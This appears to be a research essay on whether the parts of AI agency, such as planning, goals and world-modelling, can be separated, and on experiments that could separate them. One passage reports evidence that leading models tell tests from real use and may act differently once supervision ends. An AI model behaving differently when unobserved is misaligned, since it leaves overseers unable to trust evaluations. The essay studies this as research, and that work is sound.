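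| Pair | First high, second low | Second high, first low |
|---|---|---|
| Goal-directedness and planning | Thought experiment: thermostat | Measured: GPT-4o, with skill at carrying out a plan as the substitute for planning |
| Goal-directedness and world-modelling | Measured: the taxi network that found shortest routes with an inconsistent map | Thought experiment: language model that has only learned to predict text |
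| Goal-directedness and autonomy | Thought experiment: coding program that needs approval for each command | Thought experiment: lamp that blinks by itself |
| Goal-directedness and coherence | Thought experiment: board that seeks profit but votes in a cycle | Thought experiment: program that always picks the alphabetically first option |
| Planning and world-modelling | Measured, weakly: GPT-OSS-20B, whose wrong moves often suited its inaccurate map | Thought experiment: weather simulation |
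| Planning and autonomy | Thought experiment: chess engine that only advises a player | Thought experiment: street lamp with a light sensor |
| Planning and coherence | Missing | Thought experiment: the alphabetical program |
| World-modelling and autonomy | Thought experiment: weather simulation that runs only on request | Thought experiment: simple robot vacuum cleaner |
| World-modelling and coherence | Thought experiment: accurate forecasting program with circular preferences | Thought experiment: the alphabetical program |
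| Autonomy and coherence | Thought experiment: unattended trading program that anyone can money-pump | Thought experiment: the alphabetical program, with a person approving each choice |

Only three of the 20 cells contain measurements, and no pair has been measured in both directions. The thought experiments show that the concepts differ, but most concern devices so simple that we can learn little from them about how the parts behave in a capable system.

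A language model trained only to predict text seems a good example of world-modelling without goals. Hägele and colleagues say that such models are not optimisers until further training makes them act as optimisers. But people often write about characters who pursue goals, and a good predictor will reproduce this behaviour. Given the record of a chess game between two experts, the model should continue with strong moves, so it would seem to be trying to win. A game between two beginners would be a better test, because a system trying to win would still play as well as it could, while a pure predictor would continue with blunders.

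The networks in CoinRun and the cheese maze had "model-free" training, but they may still use a model of the world to pursue targets, because the term describes only how they learned. The Sokoban network learned to plan by a model-free method too. Programs with a reactive design, such as the simple robot vacuum cleaner, are a clearer case of pursuing targets without a model. Lassiter and Bent report the criticism that such a program can act only in situations its designers fully considered in advance.

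Improving one part can also affect how well another works. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) describes a hypothetical system that plans with one model of how the world changes and another of what earns reward. If the second model is biased, improving the first makes the system pursue the wrong goal more competently. *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes the opposite effect in agents that propose targets and then estimate whether they can reach them. Correcting false estimates improves the agents' skill and makes them less likely to favour a bad target.

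We still lack an example of an AI system that plans well but has inconsistent preferences, and nobody seems to have measured both properties in one system. If a system's preferences form a cycle, it has no best plan when all the options in the cycle are available. But a cycle among a few outcomes need not affect its other plans, and people who make Allais's choices can still plan a holiday. Two existing results concern inconsistency, but not the axioms of decision theory. Boddy and Joseph cite the Vending-Bench benchmark, in which agents fail to behave consistently over long periods. Hägele and colleagues found that when a model attempted the same software repair many times, its attempts with more actions had higher error-incoherence.

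An operator can easily supervise a strong planner by requiring approval for its actions, but it is harder to tell whether supervision changes the system's goals or plans. Barzdukas and colleagues cite extensive evidence that leading models can distinguish artificial tests from real use. A model that behaves differently when it recognises a test may get a different goal-directedness score once supervision ends, even though nobody has altered the model.

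### More capable systems

Some combinations should become rarer as systems improve, because the theorem of Richens and colleagues shows that a system cannot achieve broad, long-range success unless its policy contains an accurate model. The taxi network could combine good routes with a poor map only because its task was narrow.

The evidence about size is mixed. In Mishra and colleagues' experiment, the Qwen2.5 models with 7 and 14 billion parameters mostly did not pick up the habit of choosing A, so their answers still reflected their ability. Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters did pick it up, and its accuracy was only 31 per cent, compared with 82 per cent after the shuffled training. Hägele and colleagues also report a survey in which one group of people ranked AI models, humans, animals and organisations by intelligence, and another ranked them by coherence. The second group generally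 gave lower rankings to those that the first group considered more intelligent, though the survey measured people's impressions rather than preferences.

Scores for the different parts might also rise together across models. This would not show that the parts are a single property, because larger models usually get more data and more training of every kind. Similarly, the heat absorbed by equal pans of water rises with their temperature, so Black needed ice and mercury to show that heat and temperature are different.

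A low correlation is no better evidence for the division, because unreliable measures of a single ability also give low correlations. If random error accounts for half the variance in each of two tests, their scores will have a correlation of only about 0.5 even if both measure the same ability. Models from the same company also share data and methods, so eight models provide less evidence than eight independent cases would. Changing one part of a single system is therefore more informative than comparing many systems.

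### A decisive experiment

The closest precedent for such an experiment concerns kinds of reasoning instead of parts of agency. Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, gave six language models 46 tasks in four domains: language, formal reasoning, reasoning about the physical world and reasoning about people. For each task, they found the 0.1 per cent of the model's neurons that mattered most, then replaced those neurons' activations with ones from a slightly different version of the problem. This reduced accuracy by an average of 25.9 per cent on other tasks in the same domain, but by only 2.5 per cent on tasks in other domains. The pattern held for every domain and in both directions. In GPT-2, a much older and weaker model, language was separate from the rest, but the three kinds of reasoning were not separate from one another.

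A similar experiment on planning and goals could use a network that fetches whichever object someone requests. One measure would be how often it goes to the requested object in an open room, where the route is obvious. The other would be the efficiency of its route through a maze to whichever object it ends up reaching. A standard navigation score that Lassiter and Bent describe divides the length of the shortest route by the length of the route taken, so a network that takes 25 steps when 20 would do scores 0.8. The researchers would then look for one intervention that changes the network's target and another that impairs its ability to look ahead. If the parts are separate, the results might look like this invented example:

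| Network | Requested object, open room | Route efficiency, maze |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 95% | 0.9 |
| Target changed | 30% | 0.9 |
| Look-ahead impaired | 95% | 0.5 |
| Both | 30% | 0.5 |

The last row matters because of the case of Alice and Bob. A single switch can raise one score and lower another, but it can't be in both positions at once. Here each intervention should lower one score without changing the other, and applying both should lower both scores.

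Researchers would first need to check the measures on programs whose targets and search depth an engineer had set. Changing the target should affect only the first score, and reducing the depth should affect only the second. As a related check, *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) also tests its agents on levels that don't distinguish the intended goal from the wrong one, to make sure that low scores elsewhere come from pursuing the wrong goal and not from a loss of skill.

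The "sliders" that Boddy and Joseph have proposed but not yet tested might supply the interventions. Each slider would raise or lower a trait such as goal persistence by shifting a model's activations, and the system would keep adjusting them until a probe gave the desired reading. A change in that reading would therefore not show that the trait had changed, so researchers would have to measure the model's behaviour separately.

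The timing of an intervention also matters. Arghal and colleagues could decode GPT-OSS-20B's map of a grid with about 75 per cent accuracy before the model reasoned about its move, but only 60 per cent afterwards. Accuracy in decoding its next move rose from 41.5 to 66.5 per cent. The same intervention might therefore affect the map at one moment and the choice of action at another.

The two interventions should also do similar amounts of damage overall. *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) removed parts of language models to see whether reading and writing suffered differently, and controlled for overall damage by measuring how much each removal changed the model's next-word predictions. The paper still withdrew two of its measures, one because it depended on the scales chosen for the two scores and the other because it reflected a term that both scores shared. The goal-directedness formula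 carries a similar risk if researchers compare its result with the ability estimates used to calculate it.

An experiment like this could fail to find a division. In *A Neural Model for Word Repetition* (2025), researchers removed the units of a small network one at a time to look for separate routes for real and invented words. They found only a single dissociation: removing units tended to cause more errors on invented words, and removing one unit raised errors to as much as 80 per cent on both kinds. If every intervention that impaired a network's look-ahead also made it less likely to fetch the requested object in an open room, that would be evidence that planning and goal-directedness share a mechanism in that network, even though the concepts differ.
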